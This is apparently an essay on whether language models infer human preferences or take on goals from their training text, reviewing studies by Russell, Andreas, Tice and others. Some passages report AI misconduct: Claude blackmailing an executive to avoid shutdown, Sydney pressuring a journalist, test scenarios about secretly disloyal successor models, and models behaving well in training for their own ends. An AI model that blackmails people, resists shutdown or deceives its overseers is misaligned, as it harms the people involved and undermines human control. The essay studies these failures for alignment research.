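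The most reliable way to learn what a particular person wants is usually to ask, as Harriet's robot did about the hotel. But a machine that asked about everything would take up too much of people's time, and machines tend to ask only their own users. A landlord's AI assistant can ask the landlord what rent he would like to charge, but unless someone designs it to ask his tenants too, it infers what they want from whatever it has read.

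## Does language-model pretraining already infer human preferences?

Language models learned from the written record by predicting words, and no developer asked them to work out what people want. Yet a current model can explain why a guest shouldn't take a selfie at a funeral, though probably nobody wrote a rule about it. Pretraining therefore seems to have taught models some of what Russell expected machines to learn through inverse reinforcement learning. How much it taught them depends on what predicting words requires.

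### Predicting a word and inferring a goal

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the average, over the whole corpus, of:

−log P(next word | preceding text)

With natural logarithms, a word that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and a word it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Preference inference looks for a different quantity:

P(goal | behaviour)

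This is the probability that someone had a certain goal, given what they did. A model that represents goals can often predict words better, even though the loss doesn't include them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, includes an example partly written by one of the company's base models. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. He decides to protect his own ambitions and gives her a lukewarm reference.

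Suppose, for illustration, that the next word is "lukewarm" 70 percent of the time if David wants the job himself, and 5 percent of the time if he wants to help. Then:

P(lukewarm | text) = 0.70 × P(rival | text) + 0.05 × P(friend | text)

A model that did not use the sentence about David's plans might put the chance that he is a rival at 10 percent. It would then give "lukewarm" a probability of 11.5 percent, for a loss of 2.16. A model that used the sentence might put the chance at 90 percent, which would raise the word's probability to 63.5 percent and lower the loss to 0.45. Training favours changes that reduce the loss, so it favours tracking what David wants.

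A reader can also work backward from the word to the rivalry. If the reader initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that David is a rival, seeing the word "lukewarm" should, by Bayes' rule, raise that to about 61 percent. The observer learned about the farmer from the ledger in the same way.

Resnik argues that a good model of text doesn't strictly have to reproduce the hidden processes in people's heads, but that it would be shocking if today's models had captured none of them. He adds that those processes include prejudice.

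A model can also predict David's behaviour without representing his wishes. Stories often use the phrase "what she didn't know" before a betrayal, and a model that had learned only this might also assign "lukewarm" a probability of 63.5 percent and have the same loss on this passage. The shortcut would fail in a story where the phrase introduced the fact that David had withdrawn his application to help Linda. A large and varied corpus contains many such stories, which is the main reason to expect large models to represent goals as well as phrases.

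### How close is this to inverse reinforcement learning?

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify pretraining as imitation learning, in which a system copies behaviour, and contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes writing as a series of decisions. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and the result is the text with that word added, but the reward is missing.

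The mathematics of the two approaches is closer than this contrast suggests. A language model gives every candidate word a score, s, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(s(word)) / (sum of exp(s) over all words)

With only two candidate words, this is the formula for the farmer's choice, with the difference between the scores in place of b × d. The scores can therefore be read as how much a noisily rational writer values each word. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, training a model to predict example answers one token at a time is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes a similar argument about next-word training in general. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), reports a finding that every model trained in the standard way contains a powerful general-purpose reward model.

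However, these rewards apply to words, not to the outcomes that Russell's preferences are about. After "The jury found the thief", the word "guilty" gets a high score because writers often put it there, including writers who hoped the thief would go free. An observer can't infer anyone's wishes about the thief from that score without an account of why people write such sentences.

The scores are not unique either, because adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *LC-ERD* obtains a unique reward by assuming a particular kind of noisy rationality and then choosing the smallest reward that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't derive assumptions of this kind from observation.

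### One model of many writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes writing in three steps. A person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to tell somebody something, and puts it into words. The training corpus contains only the words. Andreas claims that models trained to predict the next word sometimes infer a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation affects the text the models generate.

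Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Each article had one author, and nothing in it showed which kind of author that was. He trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten statements.

The articles the model wrote contradicted each other as much as the encyclopedia did. But 31 percent were consistent with the first kind of author and 33 percent with the second. By the fifth word of an article, a simple probe of the model's internal activity could identify the kind of author 98 percent of the time. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89 percent of its output matched that author's beliefs.

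Andreas argues that beliefs belong to the writers a model imitates and not to the model as a whole. The same reasoning applies to preferences. If half of the letters in an archive come from people who want to fence a common and half from people who want to keep it open, a model trained on them should learn to continue either kind of letter. It would have learned a good deal about what each side wants, but training would not have singled out one set of preferences as what people want.

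Real text sometimes gives similar results. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activity of a single unit in the model predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a rating was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. This is an easy case, because product reviews are among the plainest statements of preference that people publish.

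A writer's goals can matter as well as their opinions. Another experiment used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard introduction, the model answered about 38 percent truthfully. The figure rose to 58 percent when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful professor named Smith, and fell below 20 percent when it contained conspiracy theories. The introductions gave no information about the questions, so they must have changed the kind of writer the model imitated. Models have improved greatly since then, and these scores are weak evidence of what current models know.

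Andreas warns that the experiments show only narrow aspects of beliefs and desires, and that systems that infer hidden causes without labelled examples often infer the wrong ones. He suggests that labelling even a few documents with their writers' beliefs and goals might help, much as a few cases with known preferences let researchers estimate how reliably a person chooses.

### From many characters to one assistant

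Marks and colleagues develop this idea into an account of chatbots. They say that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many real and invented characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues credit Andreas and several others with the general idea.

Some of their evidence looks like preference inference. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code didn't cause the broader change, because a programmer who supplies what a customer ordered need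 not be malicious.

Other evidence suggests that the Assistant is built from characters the model learned in pretraining. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas. The same pattern exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

A coin-flip test suggests that post-training adds a bias towards outcomes the assistant prefers. The researchers described two tasks, one for heads and one for tails, and stopped the text just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic assistant, continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. This pattern held across 50 variants built from five tasks the assistant favours and five it avoids. The assistant's base model typically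 gave heads and tails about 50 percent each.

In this test, the base model showed no preference of its own about how the coin landed, though it could presumably have written a character who hated the idea of poisoning a city. If the persona account is right, a model learns what many different people want during pretraining, and post-training largely determines which of those wants guide the assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, including whether an assistant could have goals that don't belong to any persona.

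### What prediction leaves out

Russell wanted a machine to be uncertain about what people want and to use that uncertainty when deciding whether to ask. A language model's output represents uncertainty about words, which is different from uncertainty about what people want.

In the earlier hotel example, the robot expected Harriet to approve the booking 60 percent of the time. Suppose the robot is buying her a sandwich instead, and every possible value is a tenth as large. A model that predicts Harriet's reply should still give "yes" a probability of 60 percent. Asking first is worth 18 for the hotel and 1.8 for the sandwich, while going ahead without asking is worth 10 and 1. If interrupting Harriet subtracts 1 from the value of asking, the robot should ask about the hotel but buy the sandwich without asking. The probability of "yes" is the same in both cases, so the robot can't use it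 alone to decide when to ask. A model may hold information about the stakes, and could often state it if asked, but pretraining doesn't require it to keep a probability for each thing Harriet might want.

The loss also treats fiction, lies and honest reports alike. Suppose a dealer selling a lame horse writes to a buyer, "The horse is perfectly sound." Pretraining rewards the model for predicting "sound", because that is what the dealer wrote. The model might well represent that he is lying, since this would help it predict his excuses when the buyer asks to bring a vet. But if the letter ends there, representing the lie would not improve the model's predictions.

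An observer has to judge whether the dealer is lying, both to work out what he and the buyer want and to decide whether the exchange comes from a novel. Pretraining gives a model much of the knowledge needed to make these judgements, but someone still has to ask the model for them and decide how to use the answers.

### How well do models predict moral judgements?

In 2020, researchers had little idea how much of this knowledge models had. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In one pair of examples, Eric sees a man running for a lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. The model has to identify which character traits fit.

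The part on well-being comes closest to Russell's notion of a preference. Paid workers ranked pairs of events by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. For instance, biting into an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above biting into a capsule of laundry detergent. Models had to learn to score events so that the more pleasant one in each pair scored higher.

Even after training on examples from the test, the models of the time had what Hendrycks and colleagues called a "promising but incomplete" ability. The test was also easier than real moral life, because the researchers threw out scenarios on which people disagreed. The workers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A perfect score would therefore show only that a model could predict what nearly everyone in those countries thinks about clear cases.

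Models can now predict many finer judgements without such training. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) created 555 scenarios by combining 37 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting, belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

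Its estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any of the 555 people's ratings. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0 percent.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of a group rates taking a selfie in a bar at 2 and the other half rates it at 8. A model that answers 5, the average, is exactly right, even though nobody in the group holds that view. Each person is off by 3, despite reporting their own view perfectly. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are largely people's estimates of a shared norm. That is reasonable for belching in church, where most people would expect others to agree, but less so for behaviour that divides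 people.

The models made some large errors, and different models tended to make similar ones. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, compared with 6.43 from people, perhaps because its rating fits reading a novel while people were thinking of a hymn book. It also rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, compared with 7.72 from people. Few writers would mention that waving there is fine, so reporting bias may partly explain the error, though the study didn't test this.

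All these models were assistants, so the results don't show how much of their accuracy came from pretraining. The results also concern approval, and people often do things they disapprove of. A passenger who rates loud phone calls on a bus at 1 may still take one from her daughter. Predicting her choice would require knowing how much the call matters to her as well as what she thinks of such calls. Kim and Lee's accurate estimates of missing poll results have the same limit, because people don't have to act on the answers they give pollsters. Accurate predictions of averages are good evidence that models have learned what people say they approve of, but weaker evidence that they have learned what a particular person would give up to get something.

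### Coherent rankings that few people would endorse

Researchers have also asked models for preferences of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one from each pair. They asked in both orders to reduce the effect of position. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average value, μ, and a spread, σ:

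P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ uses the bell curve to convert the gap between the averages into a probability, which is 50 percent when the gap is 0 and 84 percent when the gap equals the combined spread. When this formula fits well, a model's choices look as if they came from one consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models grew, and their preferences became more consistent. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

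Some of the rankings were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI would gain power through physical force.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model adopts people's preferences simply by reading about them. Hardly anyone would endorse an exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life. The exchange rates are less well established than the finding that larger models choose more consistently, but consistent preferences aren't necessarily good ones, since a tyrant's can be perfectly consistent.

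One problem is that a slight lean and a weak response to numbers can together produce a shocking exchange rate. The researchers calculated the rates from fitted curves, in which the value of N lives is a × ln(N) + b. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1 for both countries, b is 0.23 higher for Japan, and the combined spread of the two values is 1. Multiplying the American lives by ten adds 0.1 × ln(10), or 0.23, so ten American lives equal one Japanese life. Yet in a choice between one American life and one Japanese life, the language model would pick the Japanese one only 59 percent of the time. Ignoring the number of deaths is also a serious fault, but it is different from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one.

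The format also matters. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so a model could rate two lives as equally valuable only by choosing each about half the time. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that small changes to a question's presentation can change a model's answers, which is another reason to check whether these results hold in several formats. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny favouring any country if asked directly. They take this as a sign of hidden values, but a critic could argue that the two methods measure different things.

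It is also unclear where the rankings come from. Larger models' rankings resembled each other more, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because the models trained on much of the same text. Anthropic's coin test points towards post-training instead, since only the post-trained model favoured one result. That test used a few tasks and one company's model, so it doesn't rule out the shared-text explanation. Comparing how base models and the assistants made from them rank the same 500 outcomes would be a more direct test.

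### Did language models solve the problem of specifying values?

What models have learned by reading has revived an older argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had long warned that machines might pursue badly specified goals. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might fit its makers' intentions poorly. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with the example of asking a genie to save your mother from a burning building. If you ask the genie to move her far from the building's centre, it could comply by throwing her out.

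Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that models such as GPT-4 had made a large part of this problem look easier than MIRI had suggested. Anyone could ask GPT-4 which outcomes were good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's, and it generally did what its users meant. This access mattered to his argument because a machine might know what people value and keep silent or lie about it. He didn't claim that MIRI expected machines to remain ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

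On this view, developers no longer have to write down everything people care about. They can describe an outcome to a model, ask how good the outcome is, and use the answer as the objective for another system. Someone would still have to make that system pursue the objective, but Barnett quoted MIRI's writings to show that MIRI had also thought it hard to specify the objective. He restated his case a year later, saying that language models don't usually follow instructions so literally that they cause harm, as the AIs in the old thought experiments did.

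Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting something into a machine's preferences, as opposed to its predictions. The complexity of human wishes makes that step harder because a developer has to transfer something large and intricate intact. He compared progress in prediction to making better ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might use the bearings, but a lack of good bearings isn't what prevents people from building one.

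Training a system to predict people corrects its false beliefs about them, since those lead to bad predictions, but does nothing to correct bad goals. A system with bad goals can predict people just as well as one with good goals. Developers can also penalise bad behaviour directly, as they do in post-training, and some of Yudkowsky's critics think this corrects bad goals. Yudkowsky and his supporters reply that a system with the wrong goals might behave well during training for its own reasons.

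One of Barnett's critics remarked that a programmer could always have told a machine to phone a random person and ask what is good. Nobody thought this solved the problem, and the critic saw no reason why asking GPT-4 would. A defender answered that people on the phone are slow and can't follow a powerful machine's plans, whereas the machine could consult a language model at every step, or even contain one. This is an advantage, provided that the model's judgement remains sound when the plans are unlike anything in its training data.

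Yudkowsky also argued that everyday morality is the wrong thing to give a very powerful machine. He would rather it accepted correction and kept its effects small, and he said models don't learn these values from the training text because people don't have them. Another reader objected that models can learn what both ideas mean because people write about them. That seems right about the concepts, but examples of a powerful agent living by them are surely much rarer than examples of ordinary kindness.

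The results on everyday norms, and people's daily use of assistants, support Barnett's claim that a machine can state ordinary human judgements in a usable form long before it becomes superintelligent. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected such skill with language so early. Experiments on models can't show whether MIRI used to think this step was hard, because that depends on what its old essays said. Barnett wrote that MIRI's present arguments matter far more than those of ten years earlier.

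A model that is as reliable as an ordinary person may not be reliable enough if another system uses its answers as an objective. Suppose the model correctly rejects 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful plans. Someone who asks it about ten plans a day would seldom see a mistake. But a system that searched through a million harmful plans would find about 100 that the model approves, and if one of them scored higher than every good plan, the system would choose it. Researchers can test for this by searching for harmful plans that a model rates highly. Average accuracy on everyday questions is weak evidence of how such a search would turn out, because those questions aren't chosen to expose the model's mistakes.

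## Does a model trained on human writing serve human preferences or acquire its own?

Suppose a household robot watches Harriet make coffee every morning. It should learn that she wants coffee and bring her a cup, but it could instead learn to want coffee itself and take hers. A robot is unlikely to want coffee, but the same mistake would be serious in a machine that learned from people who wanted money, votes or power.

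A model's predictions may not show which of these lessons it has learned. Suppose a character in a novel says "I need a coffee" and then goes into the kitchen. A model could predict this by representing that she wants coffee, or by taking on her desire for the length of the scene. If both methods give the word "kitchen" the same probability, they have the same loss, so pretraining on that passage does not favour either. The difference matters once the model can act, for example when someone gives it an email account and a task.

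### Russell's argument about imitation

In a 2023 World Economic Forum podcast, Russell argued that language models may take on the goals of the people they imitate. Developers train a model to imitate what people write, and people write to achieve goals. Politicians give speeches to win high office, academics write partly to seem authoritative, and people in chat rooms try to persuade someone to date or marry them. A system with the same goals would be good at producing the same kinds of text. Russell called it a "reasonable assumption" that models acquire such goals in training, and that the goals then guide what they write.

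Russell's example was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages trying to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. When Roose asked for advice on buying a rake, Sydney gave it and then went back to declaring its love. Russell thought the natural explanation was that Sydney had a goal, but he acknowledged there could be other explanations.

His argument shows that having a goal would help a system imitate someone who has it, but not that the system needs the goal. A novelist can write a convincing marriage proposal without wanting to marry anyone, and a model may only need to represent the writer's goal. Sydney may have been continuing a love story in which it played the lover. Whether it was made little difference to Roose, who got the same messages either way. If Sydney had been able to email his wife, acting on a character's goal could have done as much damage as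 acting on a goal of the model's own.

Russell also considered the more hopeful possibility that imitating people might align machines with them by accident, in a talk that year which New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023) transcribes in part. He said this depends on which goals the machine learns. Some are common goals, such as painting a wall or mitigating climate change, which make everyone happy no matter who achieves them. Others, such as drinking coffee or becoming ruler of the universe, are indexical, meaning they refer to the person who has them. Because people have many indexical goals, he concluded that "Imitation learning is not alignment."

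The two kinds of goal often appear in the same text. A mayor's speech about flood defences may express both a wish to keep the streets dry and a wish to be re-elected. We would like a model to acquire the first goal and only learn that the mayor has the second, but nothing in the speech marks which is which. Even a common goal is shared only by the people who agree with it. A model that acquired a landowner's enthusiasm for fencing the village common would please other landowners, but not the people who oppose the fencing.

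Russell has since turned against the word "alignment". The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, Russell said he regretted having used the term since 2014. He called perfectly aligned machines unattainable and rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. These remarks apply to any powerful system with a fixed objective, and they are not new evidence for the 2023 assumption that imitation instils goals.

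### Does reading about AI change how a model behaves?

It would be hard to test whether training on campaign speeches makes a model want to hold office. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower question of whether text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when it plays the role of one.

They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The first model was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, about 9 percent of the web text, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving badly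 in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described AI systems behaving well. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film plots.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, with more than 2,700 documents of each kind for the average question. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so these test whether the lesson carried over. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

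| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Aligned examples added | 9 percent | 6 percent |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't. From the bad examples, the model may have learned little more than answers to particular questions. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

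A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are not evidence of a strong preference for power. These models may have answered almost at random, or strong preferences on different questions may have cancelled out. The fall to 9 percent is much easier to interpret because 9 percent is far below chance.

This supports part of Russell's concern, because what the models read about others affected what they chose for themselves. But the prompt identified the models as AI assistants, and the text was about AI assistants. A model might not apply what it reads about an ambitious senator to itself as readily. The scores also measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which isn't necessarily what the model wants.

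### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, using about 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. The pretraining text therefore still affected the models' choices after post-training.

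The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. Training on such text is still risky, because in other versions of the experiment, including ones that added the bad examples late in training, the increase in misaligned choices lasted.

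Post-training also made the model with good examples slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their safety conversations, which mainly covered toxic or dangerous user requests, and the test, which covered deception and power-seeking. The good examples also failed to prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, and they lowered average scores on standard ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

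Choosing between two written actions is much easier than behaving well, because the question's writer has already identified the opportunity for wrongdoing and supplied a decent alternative. A model could also do well by recognising the dutiful tone of the aligned answers, particularly when one AI system wrote all the questions. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests involving tools and long tasks, and that they could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

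### Why did Claude resort to blackmail?

Anthropic has studied the same problem in larger models that could take actions. In one of its tests, a model reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, blackmailed the executive up to 96 percent of the time.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or a gap in safety training might have left the model to rely in unfamiliar situations on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model used tools on its own.

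Their evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, describes a small-scale rerun of post-training in which the misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the safety training had been teaching blackmail, the rate should have risen. But the rerun concentrated on safety data, so it provides less evidence about training for other skills. In a separate test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. This suggests that safety training had taught the model how a character named Claude behaves, and that the training had less effect when the model played a different character.

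The researchers then tried to change what the model expected of AI systems. They trained it on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

News outlets widely reported that science fiction had caused the problem, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and they did not train a model without science fiction to check. The success of the admirable stories doesn't show that science fiction was the cause either, since those stories could have worked whatever the cause was. Tice's filtered model is more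 direct evidence that text about AI matters, but the filter removed news and technical writing along with the fiction, so the fiction may not have been the cause.

An article on the legal site Lawfare explains the blackmail differently, arguing that as AI systems get better at pursuing goals, they will by default use any strategy that might succeed, including crime. Some of the reasoning in Anthropic's test fits this. One model wrote that its main goal was to serve American interests, that decommissioning would stop it from doing so, and that it therefore needed leverage over the executive. But a system that pursued only results should behave just as badly under the name Claude as under any other. The two explanations may overlap, because a model could have learned from thrillers that cornered characters use whatever leverage they have.

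### Learning the reasons for good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on situations like those in the tests. Training on thousands of examples in which an assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

A much smaller set of examples, in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The model improved its own conduct by practising giving advice to others, and it also did better on a broader test of behaviour. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations similar to the test, misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

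Another result shows that a model can know about good values without fully adopting them. After training on constitutional documents, the model answered differently when the researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed. They found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Is a human imitator a safe place to start?

If models do acquire human goals, these may still be safer than arbitrary ones. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training selects for good imitations.

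Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One, which resembles the worry about science fiction, is that an imitator might come to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligent machine and continue the story by conquering the world. They think this is unlikely unless somebody arranges it. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to conquer the world.

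This is a good answer to the fear of extinction, but it doesn't address blackmail. Any competent thriller writer could draft a threatening email, and a model with an email account could send one.

Another objection is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which would discover that power helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is fairly lazy, and that predicting people requires only this kind of planning. They add that working out a plan in order to predict somebody is different from carrying it out.

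Their conclusion is compatible with Russell's argument. A faithful imitation of an office-seeker would not exterminate anyone, but it would still seek office. Human ambition also faces limits that don't apply to software. A would-be tyrant has to sleep and persuade other people to help, while a company can run a million copies of a model.

The argument for safety also applies only while a system remains an imitator. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that imitating people does not make a system ruthless, because the people it imitates aren't ruthless. But he thinks systems able to go far beyond human knowledge will have to search for whatever actions bring about a chosen result. Such a search can turn a mild aim into a dangerous one. For example, the aim of making a person happy can become maximising the probability that she is happy, which might mean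 drugging her, and a rule against lying can become a rule against getting caught. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, withdraws his earlier view that a small amount of further training would leave a language model close to a safe imitator.

Most people pursue results without resorting to harmful means such as drugging their relatives. A model that started by imitating people might keep their restraint as it became more effective. Byrnes replies that people get their restraint from social instincts, and that the influence of pretraining would fade as a system learned more from its own results. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easy test. A harder test would be to reward a model for success at business or research over a long period and check whether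 the restraint lasted.

### Does post-training decide the outcome?

Some evidence suggests that a base model's tendencies matter little because post-training determines how the assistant behaves. In Anthropic's coin test, only the post-trained model favoured the outcome an assistant would prefer. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also improved enough in post-training to overtake the unfiltered model.

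But Tice's models behaved differently after identical post-training, so their pretraining data still mattered. The best reading of both studies is that post-training mostly determines behaviour in the situations it covers, while pretraining has more influence elsewhere. This would explain why Claude behaved well in chats and badly when it had tools. Leading companies use far more post-training than Tice and colleagues did, and better-targeted post-training might have closed the gap between Tice's models.

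The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also less sharp than the names suggest. Anthropic trained finished base models on documents written in the style of pretraining text. Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model given about ten times as many synthetic tokens throughout base-model training. Developers may therefore be able to influence a base model's expectations without retraining it from scratch.

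### Should developers redesign the corpus?

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that developers should build values into the training text from the first token. They think values added after pretraining are superficial and easy for users to remove. A model trained on many different authors can imitate any of them, so Aydin and colleagues propose giving the model one point of view from the start.

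The training text would put a line like "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" before the novel. Other passages would describe lessons, friendships and conversations with a kind grandfather. The text would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption, and then to hard dilemmas in medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues expect that using a single "I" throughout would make it harder to separate the model's skills from its values.

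The proposal has no experiments behind it and is meant as food for thought. It acknowledges that developers would have to choose the values at the outset, and that the finished model might be hard to adapt to other uses. Developers would also need existing AI models to rewrite an enormous amount of text. Tice's results weaken the case for starting so early, since late additions worked nearly as well. However, the two-option questions didn't test how easily users could strip the values away.

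The *Moby Dick* example could help with the coffee problem. A model that reads "I am reading about Ishmael" has a reason to treat the wish to go to sea as Ishmael's rather than its own. But a model raised as a grandchild and a friend may also acquire a self with interests of its own. In one sample dialogue, the grandfather says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you. This recommends kindness for what the model will get in return, which is an indexical goal.

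### Treating the record as evidence about other people

Russell's design avoids the coffee mistake by making people's preferences the machine's only objective. As with Harriet's hotel booking, uncertainty about those preferences gives the machine a reason to ask. Conn (2016) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* that this uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let her switch it off, since her decision to do so is evidence that its plan was bad.

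Suppose Harriet writes in her diary on Monday that she badly wants a coffee, and on Thursday that she is trying to give it up. A machine that imitated her would acquire the craving, while one that served her would have to decide whether to make her a cup. Suppose the coffee is worth +2 to her if she still wants it and −6 if she is serious about giving it up, and the machine estimates a 70 percent chance that she still wants it. Making the coffee is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6, or −0.4. Asking first, and making it only if she wants it, is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.5, or 0.9, if the interruption is worth −0.5 to her, so the machine should ask. A machine that had read only Monday's entry and treated it as certain would value making the coffee at 2 and asking first at 1.5, so it would make the coffee without asking.

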